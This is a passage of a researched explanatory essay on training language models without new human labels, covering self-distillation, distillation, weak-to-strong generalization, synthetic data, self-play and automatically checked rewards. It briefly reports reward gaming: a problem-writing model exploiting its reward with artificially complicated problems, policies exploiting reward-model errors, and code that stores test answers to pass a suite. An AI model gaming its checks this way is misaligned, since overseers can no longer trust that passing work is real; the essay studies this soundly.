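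A loss of hesitation can't explain every failure, because in most of the experiments by Li, Xue and colleagues, answers became longer as accuracy fell. They told the teacher model to explore different approaches and not to be afraid to backtrack, while Kim and colleagues only asked for a correct solution. The wording of the prompt may therefore determine whether a student learns to hesitate too much or too little.

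The starting model matters even more. Li, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on worked solutions, after which it scored 34.7% on competition problems. OPSD then reduced its score to 2.0%, and only 3.4% of its answers still had the required format. The released Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through much more training, fell only from 62.3% to 57.9% after OPSD.

The main argument for OPSD in these experiments is that it uses little GPU time. In 50 steps, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0% using 0.66 GPU hours, while GRPO reached 37.1% using 114. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, OPSD used just as small a share of GRPO's GPU time but lowered accuracy by two to three points.

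### What happens over repeated rounds?

The LessWrong commenter quoted in the first section predicted that self-distillation would stop working after two or three rounds. Few of these experiments test that prediction directly. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report a single round, and most OPSD runs keep the original model as the teacher throughout.

If the lock-and-fork explanation is right, nearly all the benefit of Simple Self-Distillation comes in the first round. In the invented example, the lock is already at 100% after that round, so nothing remains to remove. A second round moves the fork from 38%, 34% and 28% to about 36%, 34% and 30%, and later rounds bring it closer to equal thirds. If one of the three branches were much better than the others, rounds after the first would do harm by making the model choose it less often.

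Li, Xue and colleagues tested longer training with a frozen teacher, training Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo-3-7B-Think for up to 300 steps on mathematics and programming. Accuracy and the share of problems solved within several attempts generally declined as training went on. The teacher never changed, so its mistakes can't have built up from one step to the next. The students probably got worse because they were moving steadily closer to a poor target.

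Letting the teacher change along with the student is closer to what the commenter had in mind, but two studies found opposite effects on accuracy. Kim and colleagues moved the teacher's weights 5% of the way towards the student's at each step. Answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further than with a frozen teacher. They describe a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. In U-OPSD, average accuracy was 2.4 points higher at the best checkpoint and 4.1 points higher at step 150 when the teacher moved by 0.5% per step than when it was frozen. The slower rate may have avoided the loop. U-OPSD also started from a model that answered directly, so training had less hesitation to remove. Neither experiment ran long enough to show whether the gain would last.

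Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, designed a loop for many rounds. Each round begins with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which turns the old policy into a slightly better one. RISE then builds a teacher by continuing in the same direction:

log teacher = log old + β(log new − log old) + constant, with β > 1.

Suppose one reinforcement-learning step raises the share of answer A to the ice prompt from 40% to 50%. With β = 2, the teacher gives A 60% of the time, and the student trains to match the teacher token by token. The trained student becomes the old policy for the next round, so the teacher advances whenever the student does. Li, Yavuz and Joty report that RISE beat both reinforcement learning alone and on-policy self-distillation in mathematics, science, programming and multi-turn tasks, but took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long to run.

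The extrapolation amplifies an update whether it is good or bad. If the first step had lowered A from 40% to 30%, the teacher would give A only 22% of the time. RISE uses checked answers in every round to set the direction, so its success doesn't contradict the prediction that a model learning only from itself gets two or three useful rounds.

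## Does training a larger model and compressing it avoid the need for new labels?

The teachers in the last section were copies of their students, so they could pass on little that the students didn't already have. A larger model can learn more from the same kind of unlabelled text. Developers can pretrain one and then train a smaller model to imitate its answers or token probabilities, which is ordinary distillation, and neither step requires people to compare answers.

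The first step works because predictions improve steadily with a model's size. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the average loss on new text as

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict text. The other letters are positive constants estimated from training runs. Raising N lowers the loss even if D stays the same, but only down to a floor set by D.

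A lower loss usually means better answers too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 models straight after pretraining. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, accuracy rises from 36.8% with 1.7 billion parameters to 50.6% with 4 billion, 56.7% with 8 billion, 61.0% with 14 billion and 65.5% with 32 billion. Roughly doubling the size added 13.8 points when starting from 1.7 billion parameters and 4.5 when starting from 14 billion.

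Compressing a larger model into a small one can make the small model much better than other kinds of training would. The best model cannot improve this way because it has no better model to imitate, although people sometimes take the small model's gains as evidence that it can. To improve, it needs more text, more parameters, or some further source of feedback.

### What small models gain from large ones

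Meta used this method for Llama 2 in 2023. It sampled answers only from its 70-billion-parameter model, then trained the smaller versions on the answers its reward model picked. The smaller models needed no labels on their own answers, but the large one depended on weekly batches of labels. Meta did not measure how much the smaller models gained.

DeepSeek made a more informative comparison. It had trained its R1 model to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), it then fine-tuned smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares one of these, based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with a version of the same base model trained through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The model fine-tuned on R1's samples did better on every measure, by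 2.7 to 25.6 points. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) gives the averages as 71.55 and 58.45, but also cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral in which the scores were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91.

The Qwen team also compared the compute required by two training methods. It took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a larger model's answers and continued training it with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming problems. In on-policy distillation, the smaller model writes the answers and the larger model supplies target probabilities for every token.

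| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 64 attempts | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the GPU time. The team also concluded that distillation had widened the range of problems the student could solve, because the share it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is just one more problem solved. The gain on AIME 2025 is also one problem.

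The distilled student still scored well below Qwen3-32B, one of the two models the team used as teachers, which scored 81.4% on AIME 2024. It also relied heavily on earlier human work. The large Qwen3 models had trained on problems with reference answers or test cases, and their last training stage used a reward model built from human preferences. Distillation let the smaller model benefit from those labels without any new ones.

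### Who pays for the teacher?

The GPU hours in the table leave out the cost of training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues included it in a study of pretraining, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Their students learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on ordinary web text. If F is the cost of running a model on one token, and training costs about three times as much, the total cost is

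3·F(student)·D(student) + F(teacher)·[D(student) + 3·D(teacher)].

Suppose the teacher takes ten times as much compute to run as the student, and both train on the same number of tokens. If training the student alone takes 3 units of compute, training the teacher takes 30 and computing its probabilities for the student takes another 10. With the student's own 3 units, the total is 43, enough to train the student directly on 14 times as many tokens. But if a hundred students share one teacher and its stored probabilities, the total is only 3.4 units per student.

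The experiments gave the same result. When the researchers counted the computing needed to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary pretraining always produced the better student. When the teacher already existed, distillation was better up to an amount of computing that grew with the student's size. Beyond that point ordinary pretraining caught up, and with enough data or computing distillation could not reach a lower loss. The experiments measured how well students predicted web text, so the results don't contradict the large gains in reasoning that DeepSeek and Qwen reported.

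A better teacher can also produce a worse student. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their runs, the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + g · (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′,

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens, and g is a factor that grows as the teacher improves. The second term measures how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher. Suppose a better teacher lowers L_T from 2.40 to 2.20 but raises the second term from 0.20 to 0.45. The student's loss then rises from 2.60 to 2.65. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on training as well as size, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that giving the student a larger training budget changes which teacher is best for it.

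### When a stronger teacher fails

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that a teacher's test scores are a poor guide to what a student will learn from it. Their student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had already improved. They trained it to match either the same model from before reinforcement learning or a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the student. With either teacher, the student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning.

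The larger teacher was trained with the same recipe as the smaller one, and Li and colleagues conclude that the two gave nearly the same probabilities for the student's text. With either teacher, the student therefore lost what it had learned through reinforcement learning. In another comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had not gone through reinforcement learning gained little from this 7-billion-parameter teacher, but much more from a version of the teacher trained with reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared with Qwen models.

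*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether the improved teacher helped only because it could solve more problems. It used training problems that both teachers solved or that both failed. The teacher with extra reinforcement learning helped even when it had failed all the training problems, while the teacher without it was ineffective even when it had solved them all. Problems that both teachers failed gave slightly larger gains than problems that both solved. The students must have learned something more general than the solutions, such as when to be unsure or which steps to try.

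The useful part of the teacher seems to have come more from its reinforcement learning, which relied on feedback, than from its size. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes transferring only that part, so feedback used to train a small model could also improve a larger one. The method compares the small model's token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning and trains the larger model on the change. If reinforcement learning made the small model more likely to continue "Ice floats because it is" with "less", the larger model is trained to favour "less" more too, even if it already preferred that word more strongly than the small model did.

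A teacher can also reason too differently from its student for the student to learn well. Li and colleagues found that a pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned more from a 4-billion-parameter model that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning than from the released Qwen3-4B, although the two teachers had similar scores. In such cases, it helped to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) found that badly matched pairs did better with answers sampled once from the student before training than with fresh answers sampled throughout. Very small students may learn more from a smaller teacher's short reasoning than from a large teacher's long reasoning, according to work cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

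### Turning search into training data

The best model has no stronger teacher, but it can produce better answers than usual by using more computation. The loop that gwern described in January 2025 uses these better answers as training data. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of its attempts, which gives it an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 200 attempts. If a program can recognise the successful attempt, developers can add it to the next model's training data, along with thousands of similar examples. The next model may then solve such problems in 20% of its attempts, and 200 attempts may be enough to solve problems that its predecessor almost never solved.

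The examples are only text, so the next model can be any size. Developers can train a larger one to improve on the best current models, repeat the search with it, and compress the result into a cheap model for users. "Distillation" is a misleading name for training a larger model this way, and one participant in the forum discussion of gwern's comment suggested "bootstrapping" instead.

Gwern argued that the benefit of searching for longer with the same model, which would be easier, soon levels off, and recommended an experiment with board games as evidence. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two sides of the board. Like AlphaZero, the networks learned from self-play. A tree search improved on each network's choice of moves, and the network trained on the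 resulting games.

Ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points in the range between random and perfect play. A network with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of the games. Jones then kept the networks fixed and varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each network's strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising with more search and then flattening out. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training computation cut the search needed to reach the same strength to about a fifteenth.

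This supports the idea that search and training can substitute for each other, and that a better network gets more out of the same search. The experiment didn't test the whole loop, because no larger network learned from a smaller one's games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) estimated that AlphaZero could also have become stronger in the same training time with a network up to 100 times as large, if patterns found in Connect Four and Pentago also hold for Go and chess.

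In Hex, the rules show who has won, but someone replying to gwern asked where the feedback would come from when the task is to summarise a book. Gwern shared the concern and noted that AlphaZero can't exploit mistakes in a Go simulator because there are none. If a learned reward model picks the best of the 200 attempts, the loop becomes the best-of-n sampling that Gao and colleagues studied, in which more attempts eventually lead to worse choices. The next model would then train on answers that the reward model overrates.

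### What laboratories have disclosed

gwern was inferring OpenAI's methods from outside the company. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* is better evidence that laboratories use such a loop, since it describes most of the steps.

An earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems with reference answers or test cases. The team discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, and used some of the rest to start training its new flagship models. The largest has 235 billion parameters, about seven times as many as QwQ-32B. The team then used reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with automatic checks. Next, it had the improved model write new solutions to the original problems, filtered them, and used them in the next stage of training. Finally, it distilled the flagships into six smaller models.

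The largest model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps of reinforcement learning. It had first learned from solutions written by QwQ-32B, which scores 79.5%, so it started reinforcement learning below that model and overtook it while training on checked problems. The team had kept the imitation stage short, to teach basic patterns of reasoning and leave most of the improvement to reinforcement learning. The report therefore shows that an older, smaller model can help start the training of a larger one, but not how much worse the larger one would have done without that help.

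The team still used human feedback. When QwQ-32B repeatedly failed on a problem, human annotators assessed its answers. For open-ended requests with no reference answer, the team used a reward model trained on human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* calls distillation economical and effective, but concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

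### Does size remove the reward model's limit?

A larger policy does not solve the problem of a fixed reward model, since policy size made little difference to where true reward peaked in the 2022 experiments. A larger reward model makes fewer errors with the same labels, but it still needs them. Developers could try to avoid collecting new labels by using an old, small reward model to label data for a new, large one. The large model might learn what people prefer even from imperfect labels.

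Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. A larger model from the GPT-4 family then trained on those labels, while a copy of it trained on true labels to show what it could achieve. The researchers measured the share of the gap that the larger model closed:

(accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the small model) / (accuracy with true labels − accuracy of the small model).

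If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one reaches 75% when trained on true labels, a large model that reaches 61.5% when trained on the small model's labels closes 10% of the gap. In some runs, the researchers used several steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one.

| Task | Share of the gap closed | Effect of going up in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest models | Small improvement |
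| Chess puzzles | From almost nothing to over 40% | Clear improvement, especially for large models |
| Predicting preferences for ChatGPT's reward model | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | None |

The larger models nearly always outperformed the small models used to train them, so they did more than copy. But the gains were smallest for reward models. The stepwise procedure, which comes closest to renewing a reward model only by increasing model size, did not improve reward models.

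When the two models differed greatly in size, accuracy on true preferences often rose and then fell before the larger model had seen all the data once, because it began to learn the small model's mistakes. Stopping training at the peak closed about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak required true labels. Training the larger model on the text of the answers first, without any preferences, added another 10 to 20 points. Together, the two changes closed 30–40% of the gap. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy against any of these reward models, so they did not test how the remaining errors would affect one.

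Later theory helps explain which mistakes a larger model avoids. In a simplified regression problem, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves that the larger model's error is lower than the small model's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the small model's error is 0.30 and the larger model fits its labels with an error of 0.10, the larger model's true error is at most 0.20. If the larger model fits the labels perfectly, the theorem does not guarantee any gain. A larger reward model would probably copy a preference for long answers, because any language model can learn it easily. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also identifies the small model's own error as a main limit and warns against fitting its labels too closely.

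Results can be better when a task has a definite outcome. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) organised a weak model's attempts at online shopping and household tasks into trees and searched them for the best combinations of steps. A stronger model trained on the results earned about 12% more reward than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

For reward models, the more relevant test is whether gains hold when the answers being scored change. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used reward models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to teach models of 8 billion, then tested them on preference datasets that neither the larger models nor their teachers had seen. In one case, the larger model was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its teacher on the original dataset but only 0.52 points more accurate on another. They then added a penalty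 that kept the larger model's internal representations close to those from pretraining. With UltraFeedback as the training data, the penalty raised the larger model's lead on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. With a different training dataset, the larger model was 2.61 points behind its teacher on the same test, even with the penalty.

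## Can generated or altered training data take the place of new labels?

Every method so far needs questions or text to train on, which people usually supplied. Developers can also produce more examples by altering the ones they have (data augmentation) or by having a model write new ones. An altered example needs no new label if developers know how the change affects the answer.

### Four ways to make another example

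Suppose a training set contains the problem "A box holds 24 pencils. How many pencils are in 17 boxes?" with a worked solution: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408.

| Method | New example | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the problem | "A school orders 17 boxes of 24 pencils. How many pencils does it order?" | The old answer, 408 |
| Change the numbers | "How many pencils are in 18 boxes?" | A program computes 18 × 24 = 432 |
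| Plant an error | "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58, and 340 + 58 = 398. Where is the first mistake?" | Whoever planted the error knows where it is |
| Invent a problem | "Each of 17 children needs 30 pencils. How many boxes of 24 must the school buy?" | None yet |

Rewording a problem adds no facts or answers, but it shows the model that the same calculation fits different sentences. This helps if the model depends too much on one phrasing. Rewording can also change the problem by mistake. If "A school orders 17 boxes of 24 pencils" becomes "A school orders 17 boxes and 24 pencils," the original answer of 408 is no longer correct.

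Changing the numbers in a problem adds correct answers that the training set did not contain, but the method for solving it stays the same. Any number of versions of the pencil problem would teach only multiplication. If the model recomputes the answer, the new answer is a pseudo-label and may be wrong.

The LessWrong commenter faul_sname proposed planting errors in existing solutions so that a model can practice finding them. The location of each planted error is already known, so it can serve as a label without anyone having to search for the mistake. But planted errors may differ from the ones a model makes. A model that learns to spot 17 × 4 = 58 may still overlook that it has misunderstood the question.

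An invented problem can require a new skill, but it comes without an answer. Suppose a school needs 510 pencils for 17 children, and pencils come in boxes of 24. That is 21.25 boxes, so the school must buy 22. If most of the model's attempts round down to 21, a majority vote among them will label the wrong answer as correct.

Preference labels have similar limits. Rewording the ice prompt gives another example in which answer A beats answer B, but doesn't show whether people would like answer C. Generated preference pairs can include C, but then a model has to judge it.

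### Rewording pretraining text

Rewording training text can help even though it adds no facts, because a model doesn't learn everything in the text it trains on. A model trained on a fact once, from a badly written web page, may learn it only after training on several other versions.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested synthetic data by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite web pages as either clear, Wikipedia-like prose or questions and answers. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text needed only a fifth to a tenth as many tokens to reach the same loss as models trained on original text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on the original.

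The original pages were unfiltered, so some of this gain probably came from cleaning up bad text, which a good filter might also have done. The count of training tokens also leaves out the computation needed to rewrite the pages. Kang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, which is only a rough guide to how well they answer questions.

Text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more useful for training than text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its Wikipedia-style text was consistently worse. This suggests that the gain from rewriting doesn't come mainly from a strong model's extra knowledge.

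Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested how much rewording can make up for a shortage of real text. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated as many times as was useful. They then had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite each of the 164,000 documents up to 32 times. Training on the rewrites as well lowered the loss from 3.55 to 3.41, about as much as having 1.48 times as much real text would have. The loss had almost stopped falling by the 32nd version.

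The rewriting model produced about 3.7 billion tokens, at an average of 708 per version, to save 96 million tokens of real text, or 39 generated tokens for each real token saved. Joining all versions of a document into one long document raised the gain from 1.48 to 1.64 times, and inserting generated explanations between parts of the original raised it to 1.80 times.

The generator was much larger than the student, so the student may have improved by learning from a better model, as in ordinary distillation. Kim and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains everything. First, a student five times as large gained more, although it had less to learn from the generator. Second, in earlier work that they cite, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved its factual accuracy by training on its own rewordings. Third, they compare rewording to simple alterations of pictures, such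 as blurring, which help image models of almost every size and don't require a stronger model.

The best share of reworded text in training data is uncertain. Kang and colleagues found that about 30% worked best. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), every share from 10% to 90% helped, and 60–80% worked best. Original web text was still essential for common sense and varied language. Developers already use reworded text to train commercial models. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a data company's study of its own product, it was part of the 7-trillion-token dataset behind one such model.

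### A model that writes its own study notes

Rewording can also help a trained model learn something new. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write the notes it learns best from, a method they call SEAL. The model reads a passage and lists its implications. A copy of the model trains on this list, then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

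The model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and Zweiger and colleagues tested each set with three training runs. For each passage, they kept the set that led to the most correct answers and trained the model to write notes like it. After two such rounds, they tested the model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on new passages, either one at a time or with 200 in a single training run.

| Training text | Accuracy, one passage | Accuracy, 200 passages |
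|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's notes before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's notes after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

In SEAL, training the model on a passage alone taught it almost nothing, while training on notes drawn from the passage helped considerably. Learning to write better notes added another 7.3 points in the single-passage test. SEAL needs no labels for the notes themselves, but this further improvement depended on reference questions and answers about the practice passages, which were used to identify the notes that worked.

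Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in view. This should be easier than answering from memory, but a misreading of the passage could end up in the notes, the questions and the answers.

SEAL also takes a lot of compute, because it has to test every set of notes by training a model. One round took 750 training runs and about six hours on two high-end GPUs. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. The method included nothing to prevent this forgetting.

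In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model chose how to alter solved grid puzzles before training on them. For example, rotating a puzzle and its solution together gives a new puzzle with a known answer. After training with SEAL, 72.5% of the model's choices led to a correct solution, up from 20%. A recipe designed by people solved every puzzle, but the researchers tested only eight and had picked ones this recipe could solve.

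### Rewarding a model for difficult questions

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) started from only a short prompt, such as a request for a three-digit arithmetic problem, with no passages or answer key. One model played two roles, a proposer that wrote problems and a solver that answered each one four times. The solver received a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the majority. The proposer received 1 if some but not all of the four answers agreed, and 0 if they were all identical or all different.

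For programming, the proposer also wrote five tests, and the solver's reward was the share of them its code passed. The table shows the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter Qwen models on separate test problems.

| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward only for the right answer format | 82.6% | 55.3% | – |
| Self-play without training the proposer | 93.4% | 56.3% | 34.3% |
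| Self-play with proposer updates every five steps | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

On linear equations, 11.3 of the 16 points gained could have come from learning the answer format. Learning the format can't explain the gain in multiplication, but training the proposer contributed little to that gain. Each score is the best that a run reached within 100 steps, so the scores don't show when the gains stopped.

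The proposer learned to write more complicated problems. It began with 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 it was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver dropped the fraction from 384 ÷ 104 in the second problem, so its printed answer is 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of its attempts made the same mistake, training rewarded it.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a more precise measure of difficulty and reported scores for each round. R-Zero starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each of them ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

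1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for problems worded like others in the same batch. If five of the ten answers to the pencil-box problem are 22, the reward is 1 before the penalty. With eight it is 0.4, and with ten it is 0. The reward would be the same if the most common answer were 21, because it measures disagreement, and a confusing question can cause as much disagreement as a difficult one.

After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems. R-Zero keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers agree, labels each with the most common answer and trains the Solver for 15 steps. The next round repeats the process with the updated models.

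The table shows average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Google's Gemini judged whether the majority labels were correct. In the last column, one model served as both Challenger and Solver.

| Round | R-Zero score | Correct labels in R-Zero | Score with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | 42.6 |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 |
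| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the score was falling by the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. Larger models peaked later, but models of every size Huang and colleagues tested eventually declined.

Even so, R-Zero came close to matching training on human-labelled problems for the 4-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison, that model averaged 49.9 on the seven sets after R-Zero, 50.6 after training on a labelled dataset and 51.0 after training on a mixture of both. It did better still when trained with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems, scoring 2.35 points higher than with the labelled problems alone, so labels were still useful after R-Zero.

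Much of the benefit came even with an untrained Challenger, whose problems raised the 4-billion-parameter model from 42.6 to 45.0 and an 8-billion-parameter model from 48.6 to 52.1. Full R-Zero raised the larger model only to 53.7.

### Why the gains stop

The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's answers are split, which is also when a majority vote is least reliable. The labels therefore tend to get worse as the Challenger improves. But bad labels alone don't explain the decline, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model started to get worse when about 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% correct. The exact percentages are uncertain, since GPT-4o judged 63% of labels correct in a different sample from the third round.

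Repetition may be another cause. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of problems within a single batch. It would treat "17 boxes of 24 pencils" and "24 trays holding 17 eggs each" as different problems, though the answer to both is 17 × 24. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies this weakness in such systems, which can return to old types of problem in later rounds and practise the same skills in new words. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what it can from its generated data, further training acts like self-distillation.

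In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) blame the problem writer, which over long runs exploits its reward by producing artificially complicated problems that don't help the solver. They added a third role, in which the model scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a set of unsolved target problems. With this change, a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving and, after 200 rounds, solved more theorem-proving problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts.

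This is far more than R-Zero's three useful rounds, but the conditions were more favourable. The model had target problems to work towards, and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, could reject wrong answers. *Absolute Zero* (2025) similarly has a model write programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), cites a study in which self-play collapsed unless something controlled which data entered training and tied the reward to reality.

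### Does generated data make models collapse?

Huang and colleagues suspect that R-Zero's decline is partly a case of model collapse, in which models trained on generated data lose variety and accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024 by training successive models on text generated by their predecessors. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events disappeared from the models' output, the models' behaviour narrowed, and the damage was irreversible.

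Random sampling alone can cause such losses. Suppose a correct but unusual explanation appears in one of every 1,000 texts a model generates, and the next model trains on a random sample of 1,000 texts. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the explanation. In that case, if the new data replace the old, later models have no example to learn it from.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that models can avoid collapse if generated data are added to the real data instead of replacing them. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose each model only estimates an average from a batch of n samples. People supply the first batch, and the latest model generates each later batch, with samples scattered around its estimate.

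If each batch replaces the last, every generation adds a sampling error of the same size. After 100 generations, the expected squared error is 100 times as large as after the first. If all batches stay in the training set, batch k makes up only 1/k of the data and adds only 1/k² as much squared error. The total is then proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow.

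Keeping real data prevents collapse in this example, but in both cases the estimate is no better than it was with the first batch alone. To improve it, a developer would need more real samples, or a way to correct or select the generated ones.

*Context Collapse* cites a proof that even 0.1% of generated data can halt progress as datasets grow. But in experiments by Kang and colleagues, mixtures with one-third or two-thirds reworded text beat real text alone, which is evidence that the result doesn't apply to all generated text. Textbook-style chapters, which a model wrote from an outline or a few keywords, partly fit the prediction, since they raised the loss when they made up most of the training data, especially with small datasets. The difference may be that a reworded page still carries the content of a real one. These experiments covered only one generation of training, so they can't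 rule out a slow decline over many.

In *Lecture 7* of the course on RLHF, Lambert calls model collapse an outdated worry. Lambert argues that it mainly affects a single model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output, whereas developers mix in human data, use several teacher models, remove duplicates and filter for quality. This description is closer to pretraining practice than the 2024 experiments are, because developers can keep the human text they have already collected.

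An archive of older human writing protects models' knowledge of the past, but it has nothing on events since it was collected. To cover those, developers need new web pages and a way to tell which are reliable. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) cites a projection that up to 74% of newly indexed web pages may contain text that AI wrote or changed. It also points out that thousands of models draw on and add to this shared pool, so the web doesn't resemble a chain of single models.

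R-Zero is closer to the case that Shumailov and colleagues studied. The Solver keeps its weights between rounds, but in each round it trains only on the latest Challenger's problems and its own majority answers, without any real data to correct errors in the problems or the answers.

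## How far can automatic checkers take a model?

R-Zero used its own majority votes as labels, and by the fourth round only 42% of them were correct. A calculator would have labelled the arithmetic correctly in every round. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program of this kind in place of a reward model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the verifier as a fixed procedure V that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a reward

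r = V(x, y),

which is 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the average reward with the usual algorithms. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a majority vote rewards the common wrong answer, 10 cents. A verifier rewards 5 cents, however rarely the model gives it.

### Why a checker doesn't go out of date

Unlike a reward model, a calculator has no training examples for the policy to move away from. Lean, the proof-checking language, applies the same rules of logic to every proof, whichever model wrote it. He and colleagues expect checked rewards to scale further than intrinsic ones mainly because a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves.

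Passing an automatic checker shows only that an output meets the condition being tested. Suppose people want a program that multiplies two numbers, and the test suite checks only that 17 × 24 gives 408 and 10 × 5 gives 50. A program that just stores those two results would pass. Early in training, nearly every program that passes may multiply correctly. If the model learns to write programs that store the results, most passing programs may be useless, even though the tests haven't changed. This is overoptimisation, and it can happen without a learned reward model. Checking against an answer key has a similar weakness, because faulty reasoning can lead to the right answer.

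Lean leaves much less room for this, since every step of a proof has to be valid. Its weak point is the statement being proved. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may not solve the original problem.

### Checkers with and without an answer key

Automatic checking doesn't always remove human labels. For some tasks, people still have to supply the right answer to every problem.

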